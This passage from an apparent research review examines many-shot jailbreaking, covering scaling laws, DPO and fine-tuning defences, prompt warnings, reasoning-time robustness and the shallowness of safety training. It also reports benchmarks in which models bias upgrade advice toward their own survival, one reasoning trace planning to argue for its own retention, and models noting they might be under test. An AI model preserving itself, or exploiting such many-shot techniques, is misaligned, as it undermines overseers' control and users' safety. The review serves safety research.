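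The prior shifted abruptly once the amount of fine-tuning passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. The ceilings began to change after about the same amount of fine-tuning in every model. These comparisons used models with equal training compute. When Arora and colleagues instead trained every model for the same number of steps, the smaller ones were undertrained, which exaggerated the effect of size.

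They ran a second experiment with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one not. The loss for each pair is

−log σ( β·log[p(y_w)/p_ref(y_w)] − β·log[p(y_l)/p_ref(y_l)] ),

where y_w is the preferred output, y_l is the other one, p_ref is the model before DPO, σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the training. The preferred outputs came from the favored generator and the others from the remaining four.

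DPO was much more effective at suppression. With very little data, it suppressed the four disfavored generators so strongly that in-context examples could no longer bring them back. But with enough DPO, the probability of the favored output also fell, and the learning curve eventually collapsed.

This is a known weakness of DPO. The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios in the formula, so it can fall even when both outputs become less likely. For example, if the preferred output becomes ten times less likely and the other becomes a thousand times less likely, the gap widens by a factor of a hundred and the loss goes down.

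In a toy setting, training can make a behaviour inaccessible rather than just lower its prior, but it risks damaging the behaviour the trainer wants to keep. It is uncertain how far this applies to a chat assistant, because a character in real text is far more entangled with the model's other knowledge than one of five separate generators is. The fitted numbers also become less reliable after training. The Bayesian law's error rose from 0.028 on the pretrained models to 0.070 after fine-tuning and 0.085 after DPO, and the rival formulas did about as badly.

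### Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning

In the comparison most relevant to personas, Arora and colleagues fitted the Bayesian law to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning. The tasks included the three dark-triad questionnaires and harmful requests, but not resource acquisition.

The instruction-tuned model had a lower prior for all the unsafe behaviours. But with enough shots, the fitted probability that the prompt called for the unsafe behaviour levelled off near its maximum in both models. The paper concludes that instruction tuning lowers the prior for harmful behaviour but doesn't make the behaviour harder to learn from examples. It suggests that tuning may use too little compute, compared with pretraining, to do more than lower the prior.

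The table gives the fitted values, where κ is again the share of a full Bayesian update that each shot contributes. Each questionnaire has one ceiling for the character and one for its opposite.

| Questions | κ before tuning | κ after tuning | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61 and 0.62 | 0.99 and 1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53 and 0.62 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
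| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61 and 0.63 | 0.99 and 1.00 |
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

These numbers do not fit the conclusion neatly. On the three persona questionnaires, tuning lowered κ by a factor of 2.4 to 4.2, so each shot counted for less, but it greatly raised the ceiling. On harmful requests, κ more than doubled and the ceiling fell by more than half. Tuning therefore reduced learnability for the personas only if learnability means κ, and for harmful requests only if it means the ceiling.

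κ alone does not determine how fast a model changes its answers. The gain in log odds per shot is κ·ln(P⁺/P⁻), so it also depends on the ceiling, P⁺, and on P⁻, the rival's probability of giving the in-character answer. For psychopathy, tuning lowered κ from 0.155 to 0.064 and raised P⁺ from 0.6 to 0.99. If tuning also lowered P⁻ from 0.4 to 0.01, which are invented values, each shot would add 0.155 × 0.41, or about 0.06, to the log odds before tuning and 0.064 × 4.6, or about 0.29, afterwards. The tuned model would then respond to each shot almost five times as strongly despite its lower κ, so the fall in κ does not by itself show resistance.

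The κ values for the pretrained model are especially uncertain. Its answers never moved far from chance, and quite different values of κ can fit an almost flat curve about equally well. The comparison therefore does not show whether tuning slowed the return of the dark-triad answers more than a lower prior alone would.

### A fine-tuning method that flattened the curve

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) used the same tuned Llama model but found that fine-tuning did change the slope. Panickssery had also worked on Anil and colleagues' experiments.

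Their training set was small, at about 4,000 examples. It included many-shot prompts with 8 to 65 insulting replies or 8 to 49 harmful ones, and each prompt was followed by a proper reply to its last question. To preserve the model's other abilities, they added ordinary conversations and some number-sequence tasks that require learning from examples.

A company that hosts a model can strip the standard role markers from anything a user submits, so an invented dialogue can only use made-up speaker labels. To account for this input sanitization, Ackerman and Panickssery used made-up labels in half of the many-shot training prompts.

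They then measured the NLL of bad replies with up to 48 shots on held-out insults and three sets of harmful requests, two of them from sources outside the training data. The table gives the change in the logarithm of the NLL each time the number of shots doubles. A negative number means more shots made the bad reply more likely, and zero means they had no effect.

| Test set | Original model, markers stripped | Fine-tuned model, markers intact | Fine-tuned model, markers stripped |
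|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Harmful requests, same source as training | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second source | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third source | −0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

With the markers intact, the original model's slope on insults was also −0.013, and fine-tuning flattened the slope significantly on all four sets. It removed or slightly reversed the downward trend on three of them. Oddly, the trend remained on the set of harmful requests from the same source as the training data. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that bad replies would begin to appear on that set at around 256 shots, which would require a prompt about four times as long as this model can read.

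Fine-tuning also changed the written replies. At the longest prompts, two other language models rated 97% to 100% of the fine-tuned model's replies on the insults set as appropriate, up from 3% to 4% for the original model. On the three sets of harmful requests, the share rose from between 54% and 79% to between 96% and 99%. Stripping the markers alone brought the original model to 99% or 100% on the harmful requests, but only to between 27% and 46% on insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that stripping worked partly because an 8-billion-parameter model may fail to work out what the made-up labels mean. A larger model would probably benefit less.

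### What happened to ordinary in-context learning

A defence that made the model ignore all examples would be of little use, and Anil and colleagues had warned that it might be hard to block the effect without also weakening the model's ability to learn from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether their fine-tuned model kept this ability by having it label each digit in a string of ones and zeros as odd or even. The prompts contained no instructions, only 1 to 64 worked examples. The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original.

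The fine-tuned model scored 7.73 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation over several turns, compared with 7.85 for the original, which is not a significant difference. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous. In long, friendly conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. The judges found nothing inappropriate in its replies, so this looks like a change of style, which more varied training conversations might prevent.

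Ackerman and Panickssery tried activation steering, using vectors meant to help the model tell its own text from a user's. The vectors either had too little effect or disrupted normal processing along with the attack. They also tried training the model to predict some of the bad replies inside the invented dialogues, hoping it would learn to distinguish them from its own. This flattened the slopes remarkably well, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour itself.

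### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to the made-up speaker labels in the training data. They report that without these labels, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. This explanation is plausible, but prompt length could also explain the success. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts of up to 10 shots and tested on prompts three times as long, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 shots and tested on no more than 48. Their result shows that a model can learn to disregard bad examples in prompts of the lengths it was trained on, but not that it would also do so in prompts several times longer, where the earlier defence failed.

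They acknowledge that the downward slope might return in longer prompts. But they point out that Anil and colleagues' curves kept the same slope into the hundreds of shots, and they suggest that training on longer prompts might solve the problem if it arose. Two further experiments, one training at 10 shots with made-up labels and the other at 50 shots without them, would show which difference matters.

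Even if the method holds up at greater lengths, applying it to trait questionnaires would raise a new difficulty, because persona statements do not always have an obvious proper alternative the way insults and harmful instructions do. Shots can also lead a model to express an interest in music, and users have good reasons to ask for a character, so a developer would have to decide which characters the model should decline to adopt from examples. Acceptance of shutdown may be one of the easier cases, because a developer could specify a single answer for the model to give regardless of the prompt.

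### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

Changing the prompt can greatly reduce harmful replies without any training. Anil and colleagues tested two prompt changes as defences on Claude 2.0, with prompts of 8 to 205 shots. With 205 shots and no defence, the model gave harmful replies to 61% of the test questions. Placing 20 examples of refusals at the start of the prompt lowered this to 54%. A short warning placed before the shots and again after the final question lowered it to 2%. The warning told the model that it might be about to face a trick and was free to refuse.

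According to the paper's main text, these figures are for requests involving deception, but an appendix describes 256 questions drawn from all the categories of harm. The appendix is probably right, because without a defence the model's rate at 205 shots was 73% for deception alone and 59% on average over the four categories, and 59% is much closer to 61%.

The refusals lowered the rate at 205 shots by only seven points, about what one would expect if they simply offset some of the other shots. Averaged over the same four categories, the rate was 46% at 128 shots, so removing a few dozen of the 205 shots would lower it by roughly as much. A developer would have to keep adding refusals as prompts got longer, which Anil and colleagues consider impractical.

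The warning evidently works differently. It describes the situation instead of adding examples, and part of it comes just before the model replies. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since a safe instruction kept most of their models from complying until the prompt was nearly full.

A rate of 2% is nonetheless weaker evidence than it looks, because rates near zero conceal large changes in probability, and Anil and colleagues counted replies in this test instead of measuring the NLL. The warning may have flattened the learning curve, or it may only have raised the intercept too far for 205 shots to overcome. They also did not check how often the warning leads a model to refuse legitimate requests, or try it on trait questionnaires. On those questionnaires, a warning about protecting its core values might well restore the assistant's usual answers, but it would also in effect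 tell the model which character to play.

### More reasoning before the answer

All the training experiments above used models that answer immediately. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI models that reason before they answer, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They varied the amount of reasoning and the length of many-shot prompts, and gave the models no special training against the attacks.

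Most of these tests used arithmetic. The model had to add, multiply or solve a harder math problem, while the shots were designed to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In many cases, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, though longer prompts could offset some of this decline. In some settings, a little reasoning made the attack more successful at first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the pattern in the shots.

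The arithmetic tests differ from a persona experiment in two important ways. First, the researchers put the shots between two markers and told the model to disregard any text there. To succeed, the model had to keep following an explicit instruction, which makes the test more like the warning than like an ordinary many-shot prompt. Second, each problem had one correct answer that the model could work out for itself.

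Extra reasoning helped less reliably on less clear-cut tasks. On requests for harmful information, one kind of attack (not a many-shot one) repeatedly produced wordings for which a reply did not clearly break the rules, and its success rate did not always fall with more reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues argue that extra reasoning helps a model apply a rule to unfamiliar cases. It does not supply the rule or teach the model to tell instructions from other text in its prompt.

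A model can't calculate the answer to "Is the following statement something you would say?" If training has given the model a definite position on shutdown, reasoning might help it return to that position after a hundred contrary examples. If its position is unclear, longer reasoning could shift its answer in either direction. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, expressed self-preservation more often as it reasoned for longer, even without shots.

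Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also resist attacks better when they reason for longer, provided the reasoning is hidden. When an attacker had access to the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. They add that hiding the steps may not be enough, because some attacks can extract them and some models use outside tools while reasoning.

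How much reasoning helps may also depend on a model's earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble a model's training data, and so adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. Its experiments covered several types of attack, including attacks on images. For many-shot prompts, its hypothesis implies that a model trained to keep its answers despite contrary examples would gain more from extra reasoning than a model without that training.

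## What a questionnaire answer about self-preservation can show

Training or extra reasoning may help a model keep its usual answer about shutdown, but how much that matters depends on what the answer measures. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Do you want to survive?" to illustrate the weakness of direct questioning. A model might answer "Yes" because of a disposition of its own, which would also affect what it does when someone tries to switch it off. It might be predicting what the character in the prompt would say. Or it might have matched the question to similarly worded items earlier in the prompt and repeated the answer given there.

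### Disposition, character or wording

Even without shots, a model's disposition is hard to separate from the character it plays, because the model answers as the assistant its developers trained. A "No" may only show that the model has learned how assistants talk about survival. Migliarini and colleagues make this objection, arguing that a model can deny any wish to survive and still act to preserve itself.

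Suppose that 128 items come before the question, each answered as an AI that wants to keep running would answer. (This prompt is hypothetical, and Anil and colleagues did not test it.) The items don't change the model's weights or any standing disposition they encode. They add evidence about which character is speaking, along with many phrases about running and switching off, each paired with a "Yes" or a "No". A model that predicts the character's answer will say "Yes", and so will a model that has only learned to approve of statements in favour of staying on.

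Many-shot conditioning can make a questionnaire answer much less informative, as some invented numbers illustrate. Without shots, a model disposed to resist shutdown might say "Yes" 60% of the time and a deferential model 5% of the time, so the resistant model is 12 times as likely to say "Yes". After 128 shots, the rates might be 99% and 97%. The resistant model is then only 1.02 times as likely to say "Yes", so a "Yes" is almost no evidence of which model gave it.

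A question in different words would help to show whether an answer comes from the character the model has taken on or from the questionnaire's wording. An AI character that wants to keep running should also object to "Shall we move your work to a newer system next week?", which shares few words with a shutdown questionnaire. Neither explanation requires the model itself to want anything. Davaripour similarly cautions that a preference for keeping a process running, in forced choices over shutdown, does not demonstrate an objective, motive or intention.

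### Faults in the questions

The questions also have problems. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a project from a 2024 training programme for alignment researchers, examined Anthropic's advanced-AI-risk questions. There are about 24,500 of them, all multiple-choice, in 16 categories that include desire for survival, power and wealth. People wrote roughly a third and language models wrote the rest.

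If both groups of questions measured the same tendencies, a model should score about the same on each. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions on power and 88% of the model-written ones. Over all 16 categories, the average gap was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5. The researchers reduced the gap to 2 or 3 points by generating new questions with a more recent model, but only after telling it to cover the same topics as the human writers. The original groups therefore probably covered rather different topics. Another language model rated the quality of the human-written questions at 7.2 out of 10 on average, against 8.1 for the model-written ones, so the human-written questions were not clearly better.

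The project also found more obvious mistakes. Some questions appeared more than ten times, some records had answer options but no question, and a few options contained hints about which one to choose. The answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were inverted. An inverted key turns a rate of 12% into 88%, so unless the researchers corrected the keys before comparing the groups, the error could explain much of Haiku's gap on power.

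If a question appears ten times in a collection, the shots in a many-shot prompt may already include a copy of the final question, and the model can reach the right answer by copying. If the answer key is inverted, the shots would show a deferential character labelled as power-seeking. The learning curve might look normal, and the researcher would draw the opposite of the correct conclusion.

These findings are about the multiple-choice questions, and the yes/no persona statements used by Anil and colleagues may not have the same faults. But the Survival Instinct task is part of the multiple-choice collection, so anyone using it to extend the many-shot experiments would need to check its items first.

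### Wording, answer options and consistency

A model can answer even a sound question differently when the question's form changes. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared what four models said about general principles with what they chose in specific situations, and found that a minor change in the prompt's format could often reverse the preferred choice.

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a question's wording affects a model's answers. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between pairs of values, such as privacy and truthfulness, using five versions of the question. Agreement between the versions was 0.629 for GPT-4o and 0.550 for Claude, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

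They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas, some involving power-seeking or self-preservation. They had a language model write these by expanding the advanced-AI-risk questions into detailed scenarios. One of those questions was about lying to keep another AI from being shut off. The models' choices were more consistent in the dilemmas, with agreement between different settings of 0.692 and 0.762. But the ranking of values behind those choices did not match the ranking the models stated. The rank correlation between the two was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th out of 16 values when asked about it directly, but first in the dilemmas.

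The size of this mismatch depends partly on the answers a model is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) repeated the comparison on 24 models and let them answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" when stating their values. The models used these options at least 48% of the time, and some used them almost exclusively. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, leaving out the undecided answers raised the correlation between stated values and choices in the dilemmas from about 0.2 to 0.7. Offering the same options in the dilemmas lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models, because so few definite choices remained.

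The persona questionnaires allow only "Yes" or "No". A model that would otherwise answer "It depends" to a question about its own survival has to pick one, and a few shots might be enough to change its choice. An early crossover point could therefore mean that the model had no settled answer, rather than a trained answer that is easy to change.

Language models can be very consistent when the question stays the same. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about typical chatbot habits, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and gave each one to every model 30 times, in a new conversation each time. The answers formed five stable traits, and the models' scores on them barely changed between runs (correlations of at least 0.965). But the models' ranking on direct statements was unrelated to their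 ranking on short scenarios about the same habits (average correlation −0.067).

The scores also had little to do with how people perceived the models, so a model can evidently describe itself consistently and still be wrong. When 151 people rated the models' open-ended replies, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' descriptions of themselves. For caution, the trait on which the ratings were most reliable, the correlation was −0.14. These estimates are imprecise because they come from 25 models, but the upper end of the confidence interval for the average is still just 0.18.

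### A benchmark based on decisions

Migliarini and colleagues look for self-preservation in the advice a model gives, rather than asking about its preferences. They have it advise on the same software upgrade twice, once as the deployed system that faces replacement and once as the candidate that would replace it. Both prompts contain the same test scores, which favour the candidate by up to 5 percentage points on average. A model that relied on the scores alone would give the same advice in both roles.

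The Self-Preservation Rate (SPR) is the share of scenarios in which the model reverses its advice in its own favour:

SPR = (1/N) · Σ 1[keeps the old system when deployed, and chooses the new one when candidate],

where N is the number of scenarios and the bracket counts 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A model that always recommends keeping the old system scores 0%, as does one that always recommends the upgrade.

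The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios. Each combines three to five tests from a pool of 25 with one of 23 role descriptions, one of 29 ways of presenting the rival system, and one of 55 final requests. The result therefore depends much less on any single wording than a questionnaire score does. Of the 23 models tested, 13 had an SPR above 40%. The table gives results for a selection of the models.

| Model | SPR |
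|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

A model that flipped a coin in each role would have an SPR of 25%, so some of the lower scores are hard to tell from noise, but the high ones are not random. Such a model would also reverse its advice against its own role in 25% of scenarios, whereas five of the six models examined more closely did so in 1% or fewer.

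The sixth was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reversed its advice against itself in 23.7% of scenarios and in its own favour in 3.7%. Its low SPR therefore does not mean that it ignored its role. In a further test that used real models' names and published results, it agreed to be replaced by almost any challenger, including some with lower scores. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected it. A developer who wants a model to accept shutdown may tolerate this bias against itself.

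Most reversals came when the candidate was less than 2 points better. With a margin this small, keeping the old system can be sensible because any switch has drawbacks, and the models often recommended keeping it when they compared two outside systems and had no role themselves. This neutral condition also helps to show which role distorts the advice. Qwen3-30B without reasoning had an agreement of 0.73 with its own neutral verdicts when it was the candidate and −0.36 when it was the deployed system, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 is chance.

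More reasoning reduced the bias. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot. On the Survival Instinct questions, more reasoning had increased Claude Sonnet 4's stated wish to survive. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast is another reason not to treat a stated wish to survive and a biased decision as measures of the same thing.

Some of the models' reasoning mentioned that the scenario might be a test, so the models may have been hiding a stronger bias. Migliarini and colleagues steered two models' activations to suppress this awareness, and neither model's SPR rose. They could not do this with Claude Haiku 4.5, which mentioned tests and conflicts of interest more often than the other models they checked.

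### Survival or playing the part

The benchmark removes the direct question but still assigns the model a role. A model told that it is the deployed system may argue for keeping that system because the role calls for it. In one published example, the model's reasoning includes an acknowledgment that the new system is better on every test, followed by a plan to bring up stability and integration costs "to argue for retention", although neither cost appears in the prompt. This reasoning is consistent with both playing an assigned role and trying to survive.

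Added instructions had a large effect, as one would expect if the models were playing a part. Telling Qwen3-30B to accept replacement reduced its SPR from 76.6% to 32.1% without reasoning, and from 33.2% to 3.2% with reasoning. Migliarini and colleagues see the remaining 32.1% as a sign of a robust objective that competes with the instruction. A simpler possibility is that the model still gave some weight to its assigned role. One could test this by having the model speak for a supplier whose product faces replacement, which would give it a side to defend without putting its own survival at stake.

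Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that the SPR measures choices under constraint, not underlying motives. The choices were also hypothetical, since no system was replaced as a result. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) deals with this problem for ordinary work by requiring twenty models to carry out the tasks they choose, but arranging a real consequence for a choice about shutdown is much harder.

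Studies with more dramatic scenarios have a similar weakness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two of them and finds weak but consistent evidence of self-preservation. In one, 16 models faced crises where a harmful action was the only way to protect their goals, so they may just have been solving the problem the scenario set. The review concludes that the evidence is not yet enough to distinguish self-preservation as a means to an end from simpler behaviour that the scenarios trigger.

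### Do the answers predict conduct?

The best recent evidence on this question comes from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which gave 11 models questionnaires and then measured their risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about their own confidence, and implicit bias. Questions about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. Questions about the specific behaviour predicted it much better when the model answered them in the same conversation as the task. The average correlation was then 0.40, excluding implicit bias, about as high as in studies of people. When the questions and task were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models still showed a clearly positive correlation. For sycophancy, the correlation dropped from 0.47 to −0.07, while for honesty it dropped only from 0.67 to 0.53. Assigning the models personas made their questionnaire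 answers more stable between conversations but did not restore the correlation with behaviour. None of the tasks involved shutdown, so the study has no correlation for self-preservation, but it suggests that a general trait questionnaire is a poor way to predict what a model will do in a later conversation.

### Why the answers still matter

The answers are still useful because they show which characters a model can produce and how readily. If a model consistently gives a self-preserving AI's answers, including to reworded questions, then it can produce that character, whatever its own disposition may be. The fewer shots it needs, the more readily it does so. The gain that Choi and Li got from three random examples shows how readily Llama-2 takes on different personas, without implying that the model held 99 sets of beliefs.

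This also recovers some of the information that the final answer loses. In the invented example, the resistant and the deferential model both end up saying "Yes" almost every time, but the resistant one might reach that point after 5 shots and the deferential one after 80. A developer could compare two versions of a model in the same way. If the newer version needed far fewer shots, something in its training would have changed, and the developer would have a reason to investigate even without knowing the model's goals.

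The answers also matter in practice because they could affect what a model does later in the same conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it, and that the link with sycophancy existed only while the model's earlier answers were still in context. In a many-shot prompt, the in-character answers stay in context too. If the conversation then turned to a real task, with tools and a shutdown notice, a model might continue in character even if it would have behaved well in a fresh conversation.

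A persona can change how a model describes itself while hardly changing how it behaves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) prompted 12 models to adopt an agreeable persona. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable (regression coefficient 3.95), but their sycophancy hardly changed (0.03). But the study used persona prompts rather than a hundred or more worked examples, and it measured sycophancy rather than resistance to shutdown, so a long run of self-preserving answers could affect behavior more than these prompts did, or not at all.

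## What the scaling implies about the depth of trained deference

If a long enough run of shots can bring out a power-seeking character, the deference that post-training gave the model may seem shallow. Researchers use "shallow" in at least three senses. Training may have lowered the prior probability of other personas but left them intact, so that the model can still produce them when a prompt supplies enough evidence. Training may govern only the first few words of a reply, so that a model that gets past those words continues much as it would have before training. Or a little further fine-tuning may undo the deference.

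Many-shot results can only test whether the other personas are intact. The shots don't change the weights, so they can't show how much fine-tuning would undo the training. A yes/no answer is also only one word long, so it can't show whether the effect of training fades later in a reply. If training mainly affects the opening words, the shots changed the questionnaire answers at the point where training is strongest.

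### Control over the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from. When they gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model harmful requests, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the pretrained model begin its replies with an apology and the first words of a refusal, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and that of a pretrained Gemma model fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining data includes enough refusals for a model to learn how they usually continue, so a developer could make a pretrained model look safe by training it to produce only the opening.

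Post-training seems to have taken this shortcut. On harmful replies, the chat and pretrained models' token probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones. Supplying the opening of a harmful reply raised the chat models' rate of harmful replies from near zero to over 50%. Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People rarely write examples in which a harmful reply turns into a refusal halfway through, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that reinforcement learning would penalize.

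Later work suggests that the problem lies in the training method and that developers can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a different training schedule suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100 of a reply, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through a reply, the label that normally opens an assistant's turn. The later the label came, the more clearly the model's internal state at that label distinguished harmful from harmless content. The model therefore still contained information about the harm, even where its output gave little sign of it.

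All this work concerns harmful requests, which models refuse with a stock opening, but they have no stock phrase for accepting shutdown. To find out whether deference fades over a reply, researchers would need to study longer answers or actions, for example by checking whether an agent that agrees in its first sentence to stop then carries on working.

### Training that is cheap to reverse

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples. After six updates to its weights, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

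Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general explanation, which they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can encode it briefly. Suppose a model compresses a large pretraining dataset D₁, a much smaller alignment dataset D₂, and a still smaller set of new data D₃. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly it compresses D₁ and D₂. Their theorem says that as D₃ grows,

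dγ₂/dl = Θ( k · dγ₁/dl ),

where l is the size of D₃ relative to D₂, k is the size of D₁ relative to D₂, and Θ means equality up to constant factors. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, performance on the alignment data deteriorates on the order of 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force.

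In the experiments, performance fell quickly during further fine-tuning until the model was close to its pretraining distribution, and much more slowly after that. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. The theorem is more limited than the spring analogy suggests. It treats the three datasets as if the model compressed them together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. It also measures alignment by the volume of data, which fits reinforcement learning poorly because the model learns from scores given to its own outputs.

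Both papers relate to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mostly teaches it which style to use with users. The synthetic experiments with DPO partly challenge this, since enough of that training damaged the models' abilities, not just their default behavior. But the hypothesis barely addresses how hard the effects of alignment are to undo. A model needs no new knowledge to accept being switched off, so its deference could be superficial in this sense and still very hard to remove.

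Ji and colleagues argue that models are elastic, meaning that they lose what they learned in alignment faster than what they learned in pretraining. This comparison is more informative than a report that training is easy to undo, because a few weight updates might change many other things about a model as well. The usual argument from many-shot curves lacks such a comparison.

### A theorem about long prompts

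A theorem supports the view that training only lowers a persona's prior. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently long prompt can bring out an undesired behaviour however rare training has made it.

They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour and write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture,

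P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and w is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. (They write α for w, which would clash with the exponent here.) The theorem needs three conditions:

- The weight w is greater than zero.
- Whatever the prompt, the expected score of P₋ is at most some negative number t.
- The components stay distinguishable. In text sampled from P₋, each new sentence is on average more likely under P₋ than under P₊, by more than β in log probability, however long the text already is.

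Then for any small ε there is a prompt of

(1/β) · [ ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 ]

sentences after which the model's expected score is below t + ε.

The proof builds the prompt from sentences that P₋ would write. After n of them, the expected log ratio of the two components' probabilities exceeds βn, so at least one text of that length must reach this value. For that text, the odds of P₋ against P₊ have grown by a factor of at least e^(βn). Wolf and colleagues then show that the model's expected score differs from that of P₋ by at most

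2 · (1 − w)/w · e^(−βn).

With n as in the formula above, e^(−βn) equals wε/4, and the difference is less than ε.

If w is one in a million, β is 1 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 18 sentences. If training makes the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer, it gives 25. The bound depends on the logarithm of w, as the Bayesian law does, so suppressing the component again causes only a modest delay.

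The theorem guarantees only that some suitable prompt exists, whereas a many-shot prompt contains randomly drawn items. An extension of the theorem shows that most sufficiently long samples from P₋ will also work if the log ratio doesn't vary too much between texts.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using statements about agreeableness from Perez and colleagues. A real model's components are not accessible, so they used a copy fine-tuned on disagreeable statements as a stand-in for P₋. From the first few sentences, they estimated that the chat model would switch to the disagreeable persona after about three, which was close to what happened. Three sentences is far fewer than the dozens of shots in the questionnaire experiments, but each was a full statement in character, which carries much more evidence than a "Yes" or "No".

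They also estimated that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in its pretrained counterpart. They conjectured that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so that each bad sentence in the prompt has more effect. The comparison is rough because the two models' prompts had different formats.

### What the theorem requires

The proof requires a component that has a fixed weight and keeps behaving badly however long the text becomes. Summaries often leave out this condition and say that a prompt can bring out any behaviour that has a nonzero probability.

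A model might give a self-preserving answer to one question in a thousand, at random, regardless of what came before. The probability of n such answers in a row is then 0.001^n, which approaches zero as n grows. If the model contained a component of positive weight w that always answered this way, that probability would be at least w for every n. So the model has no such component, and the theorem doesn't apply. These rare answers would be a reliability concern, but a long prompt would not make them more common.

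Given the mixture, the change in weights is arithmetic. A model's probability for the next sentence is the probability of the text with that sentence divided by the probability of the text without it, and Bayes' theorem follows from this. The evidence against a Bayesian account of in-context learning is therefore best used to question the mixture, and whether stable components describe a real model.

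Wolf and colleagues offer some support for the mixture. They trained a simple classifier on the internal representations of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. It averaged 95% accuracy at separating desired from undesired statements across 100 behaviours, and reached 93% for the desire to acquire power. A model with a power-seeking component must be able to tell power-seeking statements apart, but a model could also do this without having such a component.

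The requirement on β can be weaker. If the evidence from each sentence fades as n^(−η), with η between 0 and 1, the total still grows without limit, roughly as n^(1−η). Bigelow and colleagues use the same expression for accumulating shots. If the evidence fades faster than 1/n, the total stays finite, and a low enough starting weight would stay low however long the prompt. Even if the total does grow without limit, the prompt the theorem requires may be too long for the model's context window.

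The theorem therefore allows for deep deference, but to achieve it, training would have to remove the persistent character or make further examples of that character have less and less effect. None of the many-shot studies tested whether any developer has done this for acceptance of shutdown.

### The argument from an unchanged exponent

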